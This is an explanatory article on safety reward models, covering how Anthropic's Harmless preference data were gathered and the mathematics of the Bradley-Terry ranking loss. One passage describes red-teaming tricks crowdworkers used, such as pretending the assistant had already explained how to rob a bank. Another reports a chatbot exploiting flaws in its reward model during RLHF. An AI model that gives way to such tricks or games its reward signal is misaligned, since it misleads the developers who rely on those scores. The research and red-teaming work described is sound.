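# Safety reward models trained on pairwise preferences: the binary ranking loss and accuracy on Anthropic Harmless data

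## What a safety reward model is and what the Anthropic Harmless data contain

A safety reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which should be higher for safer responses. Chatbot developers use these models in place of human judges because training a chatbot requires judgements on hundreds of thousands of replies, and people read slowly. The reward model learns from human judgements, usually in the form of preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the one a person preferred labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

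Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected the preference pairs that much public work on safety reward models has since relied on. The public release, HH-RLHF, has a helpful part and a harmless part, and researchers usually call the harmless part Anthropic Harmless.

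### What goes in and what comes out

The last layer of an ordinary language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In *LLAMA 2*, an account of how Meta built its chatbot of that name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) made a reward model by replacing this layer with one that outputs a single number and keeping the rest of the network. The model's input is the response and its prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation.

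A safety reward model is trained on pairs of responses, but once trained it can score a single response. One example on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing trained models, is a version of GPT-2 large, a small and old language model, trained on Anthropic Harmless. The sample code on its model card passes in a message from someone just out of jail who wants suggestions for the future, along with an abusive reply telling the person to go back there. The model returns one number, which is its score for that reply.

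That number has no unit and no natural zero. Bai and colleagues, who call their reward models "preference models", warn that the scores are not directly meaningful and work with the differences between them. If one reply scores a point higher than another reply to the same prompt, the model predicts that people will tend to prefer it. A score of 2 means very little without another reply's score to compare it with.

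Annotators gave this feedback by comparing two replies and judging which was worse. Some developers have instead collected absolute ratings, roughly like grading each reply for safety from 1 to 5; Bai and colleagues mention Google's LaMDA as an example. Comparisons don't need a shared scale, which is useful because annotators grade differently from one another and the same annotator's standards drift over a long day of unpleasant reading. Comparisons also suit safety because nobody has managed to define it well. According to Bai and colleagues, human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. Touvron and colleagues chose binary comparisons mainly because this let them collect the greatest variety of prompts.

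A pairwise comparison records which of two replies is better, but not how good or bad either one is. Two excellent replies and two appalling ones produce the same kind of record, with one reply chosen and the other rejected. This may be tolerable for helpfulness, but it causes problems for safety, as the Anthropic data show.

### What developers do with the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns the score into a training signal. In the version that Bai and colleagues used, the researchers first train the reward model on comparisons. They then take the prompts from those comparisons and let the chatbot write a response to each. The reward model scores the finished response, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity that this procedure maximises is

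r_total = r_RM − λ · D_KL(policy ‖ policy₀)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, "policy" is the chatbot as it currently stands and policy₀ is the chatbot before this training began. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart in the probabilities they give to texts, and λ sets the price of drifting. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They trained on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model had written. Nobody reads the replies to half a million prompts, so a flaw in the score becomes something the chatbot can exploit. To see this happen, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against only one of the two. Both reward models agreed about the chatbot's progress up to about 150,000 training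 samples. Beyond that, the one in the training loop gave the higher marks.

Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring response. Anthropic's annotators were shown a system of this kind, most often with N = 16. Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores for N from 1 to 100. The highest score rose with N while the median stayed flat, and they interpreted the gap between the two as the potential gain from selection. They then trained the chatbot on the highest-scoring responses. Both papers call best-of-N selection "rejection sampling". The highest score rises with N whether or not the reward model is right, so a large N also gives more chances to select a response that the model overrates.

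### Why safety gets its own pairs

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on the prompts that matter most for safety. Touvron and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making a bomb, which could count as helpful but are unsafe. An annotator asked only which of two replies is "better" has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the label doesn't show how they did so. Collecting preferences for helpfulness and safety separately avoids this problem. It also lets developers write guidelines for each task, such as telling the safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts.

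The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also appears in the trained models. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing useful about harmlessness would score at chance, so a lower score means it had learned something close to the reverse. Training on a mixture helped, and larger models handled both kinds of data better.

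In a more recent paper, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part or both, and tested them on three newer benchmarks. The models trained on both parts often did worse than those trained on only one. This is less encouraging about mixing the data than Anthropic's result, but the two need not conflict, since Tanwar and Atanasova used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, while Anthropic's largest had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

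### How Anthropic collected the harmlessness data

The annotators were crowdworkers in the United States. Most came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the rest came through the freelancing site Upwork. Bai and colleagues accepted only Mechanical Turk workers with the "Masters" qualification. About 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers daily on Slack. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked on a less regular schedule and mainly did the harmlessness task, so a model trained on these data learns to predict their sense of what counts as harmful more than anyone else's. Of the 115 people in that group who answered a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white and 74 had a college or graduate degree.

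Anthropic chose workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels, because this was quicker and the researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. The researchers also tried having workers rate one another's conversations, but gave up on this as a measure of quality, partly because workers who took on difficult topics got lower agreement scores. When the researchers later compared the workers' labels with their own, agreement was poor.

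The harmlessness task was red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find where it fails. Workers saw a pop-up headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", with instructions to get the assistant to be obnoxious, offensive and harmful. They could ask for help with a crime or try to draw out abusive language. Partway through the project, the select workers received a list of suggestions. One was to pretend that the assistant had explained the day before how to get away with robbing a bank, and to ask for a few more tips. Another was to ask nonsense questions, such as why one should put machine screws in the pasta, and see whether the assistant played along. The list also included a suggestion to treat confident factual errors as a kind of harm.

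Bai and colleagues deliberately did not define harm for the workers, hoping to get varied prompts. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit of the dataset, grouped the prompts by topic and found clusters on racist language, theft, other crimes, pranks, offensive language, sex, privacy, violence and drugs. A tenth cluster held prompts that were very unlikely to provoke anything harmful, such as a question about whether time flows only forwards. The data don't record severity, so one worker's question about what the assistant would write in alphabet soup counts as much in training as another's question about a violent crime.

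At each turn of the conversation, the worker saw two replies and picked the *more harmful* one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In the finished dataset, the reply the worker picked is therefore labeled "rejected" and the other "chosen". Workers could also rate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest rating and treated the rest as equal, so the data contain no ties or degrees of preference.

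Anthropic continued each conversation from the more harmful of two replies because an attacker who has coaxed something harmful out of a chatbot wants to press on from there, and it wanted to see how far that could go. Early versions of the task had asked workers to provoke harm and then pick the *least* harmful reply, which confused some of them and led to errors. But the researchers came to regret how the new design shaped the data. Each conversation gets worse as it goes on, because every later turn builds on the worse reply. Beyond the first turn, the models almost never saw a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues concluded that the data teach a model what to avoid but not what to do instead, and they advised others to let workers steer conversations towards the better reply.

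Nearly all the replies came from language models with 52 billion parameters, and the two replies in a pair could come from the same model or different ones. Bai and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the kind of system that produced the replies.

| System that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N selection from that model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
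| Models after RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

A context-distilled model is trained to behave as though a long prompt of helpful, honest and harmless example dialogues came before every conversation. It was the weakest of the three systems, and it wrote almost all the replies in the harmlessness data. The helpfulness data include replies from the stronger models Anthropic developed as the project went on, but the harmlessness data contain none from a chatbot trained with RLHF.

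### What a record looks like

Each record holds two complete dialogues as plain text, with each turn labeled "Human" or "Assistant". The dialogues differ only in the assistant's last reply, so the comparison is always between two replies to the same context.

In an invented example, milder than most of the real ones, both dialogues in a record begin with three identical turns. A person asks how to take a colleague's lunch from the office fridge without getting caught, the assistant asks what kind of lunch it is, and the person says it is a curry with the colleague's name on the lid. In the chosen dialogue, the assistant then suggests asking the colleague to share or buying another curry. In the rejected dialogue, it recommends waiting until the colleague is in a meeting.

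Suggesting that the user wait for the meeting was "rejected" when the other reply suggested asking. If the other reply had instead been to take the curry straight away and blame the cleaner, and the worker had picked that one as more harmful, the same advice to wait would have been "chosen", even though it is still advice on stealing lunch.

"Chosen" means the less harmful of two replies, which is often still harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled a random tenth of the chosen dialogues, about 4,200, by hand. They judged 43.7% harmful because the assistant went along with the request or voiced hateful opinions, and was chosen only because the alternative was worse. In one of these, a person wants to pay an undocumented worker off the books, and the assistant agrees to help and then recommends places to buy a slave. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed in some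 way, by misunderstanding the question, repeating it or producing gibberish. One reply to a request for rude words consisted of a placeholder where a word should have been. Only the remaining 11.8% were harmless in the way most people would expect, with the assistant declining for safety reasons or explaining what was wrong with the request.

These shares come from a single reading of each dialogue by the auditors. When they labelled 400 of the dialogues a second time, agreement on individual dialogues was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the totals were similar, with 162 harmful dialogues in one pass and 170 in the other. The shares may also overstate how often the chosen last reply is harmful, because a dialogue of several turns includes replies that the worker had earlier picked as more harmful, and both versions share that history.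 Even allowing generously for this, a large share of the chosen replies are ones that no developer would want a chatbot to give.

The preferred reply in a pair may itself be unsafe. A reward model can still learn from such a pair, because training uses only the order of the two replies. The problem arises when someone reads the model's score as a verdict on whether a reply is safe. Nothing in the data marks the point where replies stop being unsafe, and a model can rank many of the pairs correctly by learning to score a useless reply above a toxic one.

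### Size and current use

Bai and colleagues used 95% of their data for training and held back 5% for testing. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a method for training chatbots from rankings, reports 42,537 training pairs and 2,312 test pairs in the public harmless subset, or 44,849 in all. The subset is called "Harmless base", and the size of its training split is consistent with the 42,000 comparisons with the context-distilled model. *CLHA* lists no separate subset for the 2,000 comparisons with best-of-N selection. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons, so the whole subset comes from roughly 11,000 conversations, and pairs from the same conversation share much of their text.

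Other papers report different totals. Touvron and colleagues, who used the data to train Meta's safety reward model, count 43,966 comparisons, about 2% fewer than the two public splits combined, presumably after some filtering. They report that dialogues average three turns and replies average 46 tokens, a few sentences at most. Replies in Meta's own preference data are five times as long. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) drops every sample with more than 512 tokens, which leaves 35,908 pairs for training and 1,927 for testing. *CLHA* moves 280 samples from the combined helpful and harmless test data into a validation set. Two papers that report accuracy on "the harmless test set" may have scored their models on different pairs, so small differences between their results deserve some caution.

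Developers still train on HH-RLHF, although its conversations are with a language model of early 2022. Chatbots in 2026 write far longer and better replies, and the bank robbery trick would work on few of them. Tanwar and Atanasova report that, as of October 2026, the dataset had over 28,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face and developers had used it to train more than 501 publicly available reward models. Two years earlier, the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues had counted more than 200 models of any kind trained on it.

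Researchers use the dataset partly because training on it changes a chatbot's behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that in the original experiments the chatbot trained on both parts was significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness alone. Tanwar and Atanasova chose HH-RLHF partly because its division into two parts lets them train a helpful, a harmless and a mixed reward model under the same conditions. Some researchers also use the dataset out of habit. Among 100 prominent papers citing Bai and colleagues that the auditors surveyed, fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a convenient benchmark for preference-learning methods or cited the paper as background.

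## Deriving and computing the binary ranking loss

Training a reward model gradually reduces a loss, a number that is small when the model does what its developers want. For preference pairs, the loss should be small when the chosen response has the higher score and large when the rejected one does. The standard choice comes from a statistical model for ranking items by paired comparison, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in a 1952 paper. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same model in the 1920s to rate tournament players.

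### From win probabilities to a loss

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength p. The probability that item 1 beats item 2 is its share of their combined strength:

P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

A team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 in three games out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so machine learning researchers write each strength as p = exp(r), where the score r has no such restriction. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) then gives

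P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of 1.10 and 0, and σ(1.10) is 0.75 as before. The score difference is the log odds of a win, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing.

In a reward model the items are two responses to the same prompt x. If y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, the model assigns the annotator's actual choice a probability of σ(d), where d = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r). If the choices in a dataset of n pairs are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the n values of σ(d). Maximum likelihood means picking the network's parameters so that this product is as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,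 and flipping the sign turns it into something to minimise:

L = −(1/n) · Σ log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The binary ranking loss for a single pair is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). Touvron and colleagues started from this formula for Meta's two reward models, then added a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response.

The binary ranking loss is the loss from logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the difference between two scores. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall, who made an item's score a weighted sum of its measured features. The last layer of a reward model does the same by computing r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and response.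 Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score removes b and leaves w·(h_c − h_r), so the regression depends only on the difference between the two representations. The main change since 1973 is that training now adjusts the features as well as the weights.

The independence assumption is wrong for most preference data, including Anthropic's, where several pairs come from one conversation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran into a severe case of this at OpenAI. Their annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and K ranked responses yield K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt could supply 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response turned up in up to K − 1 separate updates.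 They fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs at once and averaging:

loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) · E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))]

where E is the average over the dataset. With K = 2 the factor in front is 1 and the formula is the one in the Llama 2 paper.

### A worked example and the gradient

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371 (natural logarithm). If the annotator had picked the other response, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.310 and the loss 1.171.

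Training adjusts the scores according to the derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d, which is σ(d) − 1. Its magnitude, 1 − σ(d), is the probability the model assigns to the annotator preferring the rejected response. This gradient weight is 0.310 in the example and 0.690 with the order reversed. The loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, in proportion to this weight.

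| Score difference (chosen − rejected) | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 4 points has about 55 times the weight in the gradient of a pair that it ranks correctly by 4 points. As training goes on, more of the learning comes from pairs that the model still gets wrong or can barely separate. This is efficient if the labels are right. But if an annotator mislabeled a pair that the model confidently ranks correctly, that pair pushes the model in the wrong direction with close to the maximum weight.

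The weight gets very small but never reaches zero. For any single pair, a wider gap means a lower loss, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can still reduce its loss by doubling all its scores. Only conflicting labels or the end of training stop the gaps from growing. This is one reason the size of a score has limited meaning.

The gradient weight is also only part of the story. By the chain rule, the update to the network's parameters θ is proportional to

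∇L = (σ(d) − 1) · ∇(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

and the second factor depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that for the last layer this factor is exactly the distance between h_c and h_r, and that for the rest of the network the distance gives an upper bound under a smoothness assumption. They then grouped pairs with nearly equal score differences and found that, within each group, updates grew with distance. Two responses that look almost alike to the network can produce a weak update even when it ranks them the wrong way round.

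In the benchmark that Xie and colleagues examined, the two responses were far apart in safety pairs and close together in reasoning pairs. Their example of a safety pair, a refusal and an answer to a harmful question, is very easy to tell apart. Many pairs in Anthropic Harmless consist of two bad replies that differ in degree, and these probably behave more like the reasoning pairs, though nobody seems to have measured this. The proposed fix, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two responses, relative to a running average. It raised accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning category by more than 5%.

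### Why the score has no zero point

Let g be any function of the prompt alone, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + g(x). For any preference pair,

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + g(x) − r(x, y_r) − g(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so the two models have the same loss on every pair. Collecting more pairs therefore can't help a developer choose between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition. Textbooks often give a weaker version in which g is a single constant, as Lambert (2025) does in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For safety, however, it matters a great deal that the shift can differ from prompt to prompt.

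Adding a constant to every score on one prompt changes neither the binary ranking loss nor the order of any preference pair, but it can make a filter with a fixed threshold fail. For example, a reward model might score refusals at 2 and compliance at −1, both for a request to help steal a colleague's lunch and for a request to help build a bomb. A filter that blocks every response scoring below zero would work with this model. If 5 is added to every score on the bomb prompt, the refusal there scores 7 and the bomb instructions score 4, which is higher than the refusal to help steal the lunch. The filter would then let the bomb instructions through.

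Real reward models don't add arbitrary numbers to the scores for particular prompts. The same network scores responses to every prompt, and what it learns from one prompt carries over to others, so scores may well track safety across prompts to some extent. But the loss doesn't ensure this, and a developer who wants to rely on it has to test for it.

The effect of the prompt-dependent offset g(x) depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, so g(x) cancels. In reinforcement learning, adding g(x) shifts the reward of every response to a prompt equally, so the best strategy doesn't change. Before this stage, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This sets only one constant for the whole model, so g can still vary between prompts.

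Comparisons of scores across prompts are more exposed to g. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a safety reward model with the binary ranking loss and used it to follow chatbots through five rounds of attack. They counted a chatbot as having flipped from safe to unsafe when its score fell by at least a set threshold from one turn to the next. The prompt at each turn includes the whole conversation so far, so the two scores belong to different prompts and part of the fall could come from g.

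Doubling all the scores changes the loss, so the labels carry some information about how wide the gaps between responses to the same prompt should be. But a gap reflects how much annotators agree, not how much harm a response does. A gap of 0.8 means that about 69% of annotators would pick the first response. Annotators might all agree that a mild insult is worse than a friendly reply, but split evenly over two sets of bomb-making instructions. The first pair would then have the wider gap, although the insult does far less harm than the instructions. The loss ranks the responses to each prompt but provides no common scale for comparing harm across prompts. Developers who want a boundary between safe and unsafe responses have to add it separately, as cost models do.

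### When both responses are unsafe

The lack of a boundary between safe and unsafe responses matters because few pairs contain one of each. Touvron and colleagues report that in Meta's safety data, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe in only 18% of pairs. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%.

When both responses are unsafe, the loss still raises the score of the less harmful one, but the pair doesn't teach the model that refusing would be better than either. The model has to learn that from pairs with a good refusal, which are scarce in the Anthropic data. Zhang and colleagues' notation can obscure this problem, because y_s and y_u look like abbreviations for "safe" and "unsafe", but they define y_s only as a response considered safer than y_u.

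### When annotators disagree

The Bradley-Terry model has room for disagreement, since it predicts probabilities. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose response A over response B. The average loss over many annotators is

−0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log σ(−d)

and its derivative, σ(d) − 0.7, is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, or d = 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero. In most datasets each pair has only one label, so the model can recover such percentages only by treating similar pairs as if they were repeated votes.

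Disagreement between annotators also limits how low the average loss can go. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, each annotator would pick the majority's favourite about 84% of the time, and even a perfect model would have an average loss of about 0.45. A training loss well below that minimum suggests that the model is memorising individual labels.

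Sun and colleagues assume that each response has one true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases always has a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives a similar model that Thurstone proposed in 1927.

This is a strong assumption for harmlessness. It requires people's biases to vary equally on every topic, yet they surely differ more over jokes about religion than over instructions for poisoning someone. Assuming a single true value also means that a minority's consistent moral view has the same effect on the loss as careless clicking. If 30% of annotators think that a reply demeans a group and 70% don't notice, the model learns the majority's order with a somewhat smaller reward gap.

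*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) takes up this last problem by distinguishing comparisons that are hard because the two responses are about equally good from those that are hard because the important difference is difficult to spot. Both produce near-even votes, and under the Bradley-Terry model both imply a small gap in quality. A medical answer with a fatal dosage hidden in fluent text would be an example of the second kind. More labels of the same sort don't help, because they only make the estimate of the near-even split more precise.

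Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an existing experiment, 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices contained almost no information about how large the difference was, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging bars is very different from judging harm, but decision times are easy to collect.

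### When preferences go round in a circle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, since A would have to score higher than itself. If the three preferences are equally strong, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model learns no ranking from them.

Scores can fail to fit the observed log odds even without a circle of this kind. Xing proves that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and that these scores are then unique up to an added constant. For example, if A beats B with log odds of 1 and B beats C with log odds of 1, A has to beat C with log odds of 2. When the condition fails, training still produces scores, roughly those whose differences come closest to the observed log odds.

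The fitted scores can rank replies in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, B gets a higher fitted score than A. B's advantage over C is easy to notice, so B wins that comparison often enough to outscore A, which wins both of its comparisons by smaller margins. In a safety dataset, a reply that is obviously better than crude abuse could similarly score higher than a better reply whose merits are harder to see.

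How often this happens in practice is unclear. Xing tested for circular patterns in 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and found more than chance would produce. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from noise alone. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win, and pooling votes from different people and prompts can itself create such patterns. Giving each chatbot a single score can fit the votes closely, though not exactly. Anthropic Harmless can't show how often circular patterns occur in safety judgments, because each context has only two replies and a circular pattern needs at least three.

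### Whether a reward model needs Bradley-Terry at all

With only one pair per context, there are too few comparisons for any method to estimate a separate strength for each response. Sun and colleagues point out that on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, around 130 chatbots had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each. Estimating the strengths of N players takes at least on the order of N·log N comparisons, but a reward model's training data typically contain N responses and N/2 comparisons, with each response appearing once. The reward model also has to score responses it has never seen.

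It can do so only because it predicts scores from features, and the paper proves a convergence result for this case. The setting is a small network trained on fixed embeddings, which are lists of d numbers that a language model has already computed for each prompt and response. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and very lopsided comparisons are rare, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, at the rate

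n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

where n is the number of pairs, β measures how smooth the true reward is and α how rare lopsided comparisons are. The differences between predicted scores approach the true differences as well.

This shows the method is sound in principle, but the rate is extremely slow. With β = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, which is modest for a language model, ten times as much data would shrink this term by less than 1%. Reward models do learn from tens of thousands of pairs, so something else must explain their success. Perhaps human preferences depend on far fewer than 1,000 features. The result also covers only fixed embeddings, whereas developers of safety reward models usually train the whole network.

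The bound on score differences contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a probability of preferring the first response. The factor is 4 for an even pair and about 101 when p is 0.99, so the bound is much looser when one response is strongly preferred. This matters for safety because the data constrain the score gap least when a good refusal is compared with something appalling. They may establish beyond doubt which response is better but still leave open whether the gap is 5 points or 10.

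Sun and colleagues argue that the size of the gap often doesn't matter. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Any increasing function of the true reward is order-consistent, and best-of-N selection picks the same response whichever of these functions it uses. On this view, the Bradley-Terry probabilities are a way to get the order right, and any other method that does so would also work.

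The argument is correct for best-of-N, but it isn't enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, because the training weighs each gain in score against that penalty. Widening the gap between the two best responses from 1 point to 10 doesn't change their order, but it makes the chatbot move much further towards the best one.

The paper also proves that a model which closely matches noisy annotators will mostly match the true order if the annotators are usually right. The proof requires the model to agree with the annotators on more than 85% of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models agreed on only 72.4% of pairs, even with the annotators who had supplied their training data.

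Sun and colleagues propose using an ordinary classifier instead. They split up the pairs, label every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, and train the classifier to predict the label of a single response. The score is the log odds of its prediction. Developers can then use any off-the-shelf classification method, and the target is less noisy because the classifier estimates a response's chance of being preferred to other responses in general, rather than to one particular response.

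Adding a constant to a classifier's scores changes its loss, so the scores have a fixed zero point. A score of zero means that a response is as likely to be chosen as rejected. A harmful response that is usually paired with worse ones will score above zero, so zero does not separate safe responses from harmful ones.

To compare the two methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with prompts from Anthropic's harmless and helpful data. Six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote new responses. An existing reward model, whose scores the researchers treated as the true ones, labeled pairs of these responses, with more errors when the two scores were closer. The researchers then trained small reward models on the labels, used each to pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and measured how much the true score improved.

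The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models when many labels were wrong, including at the default setting, where the error rate was 28% on the harmless prompts. They continued to do better as the number of labels rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels on harmlessness are probably closer to the higher error rates, which favours the classifier. But the experiments used no human labels, and the reward models were small and used fixed embeddings, so the results may not apply to a large network trained end to end.

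The experiments also included comparisons between responses to *different* prompts, which improved the reward models substantially. These comparisons helped most when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality, as randomly drawn pairs usually were. A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), explains that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes.

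For safety, such comparisons would have a further advantage. When the two prompts differ, g(x₁) and g(x₂) no longer cancel, and with enough comparisons linking the prompts, the loss would put all the scores on one scale, up to a single constant. But people would find these pairs much harder to label than two replies to the same request, because they would have to decide, for example, whether a racist joke is worse than advice on shoplifting. The simulated annotator only had to compare two scores. If it was trained only on same-prompt pairs, however, those scores included the offsets that the binary ranking loss leaves undetermined.

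## Adding preference strength and a safe/unsafe boundary to the loss

The binary ranking loss uses only which response in each pair the annotator preferred. Annotators can also report how strongly they preferred it and whether each response is safe. Adding a margin to the loss accounts for preference strength. Safety labels can make a score of zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, and some developers now train safety models on these labels without preference pairs.

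### A margin for strong preferences

Meta's annotators chose one of two responses and then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered being unsure). Touvron and colleagues turned each rating into a margin m and subtracted it from the score difference:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

In the earlier worked example, the chosen response leads by 0.8 and the loss is 0.371. A margin of 1 turns that lead into a deficit of 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.798. The gradient weight rises from 0.310 to 0.550, so training on this pair pushes the two scores apart more strongly, even though the model already ranks the responses correctly.

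Touvron and colleagues tried a small and a large set of margins. The table shows how each set affects a pair with a score difference of 0.8.

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Loss | Large margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.798 | 3 | 2.305 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.629 | 2 | 1.463 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.487 | 1 | 0.798 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.371 | 0 | 0.371 |

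They tested the margins on the helpfulness model only, and measured its accuracy (in percent) on Meta's own helpfulness pairs.

| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

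The margin helped most on the pairs with the clearest preferences, which Touvron and colleagues consider the most important for improving the chatbot. On the closest pairs, the large margin did slightly worse than no margin. Overall, the margin raised accuracy by at most half a point. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches. Even if all 14,000 had been helpfulness pairs, an accuracy near 63% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs removes some of that noise, but the effect is still small.

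The margin also pushed the scores towards the extremes and split them into two groups, more sharply with the large margin. The earlier pair, on which 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, shows why. If everyone rates their choice "significantly better", the score gap that minimizes the loss is 0.85 without a margin, 1.43 with a margin of 1 and 3.29 with a margin of 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.29 would mean that 96% of annotators prefer A.

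Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a shift, and suggested work on calibrating the scores.

### Other ways to use preference strength

Meta dropped the margin a year later, for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Changes in the ratings may also have reduced its benefit. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings rose from batch to batch because the chatbot's responses were getting better and harder to tell apart. Pairs with that rating have a margin of zero, so the margin affected a shrinking share of the data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most reward models use the standard loss with no added terms.

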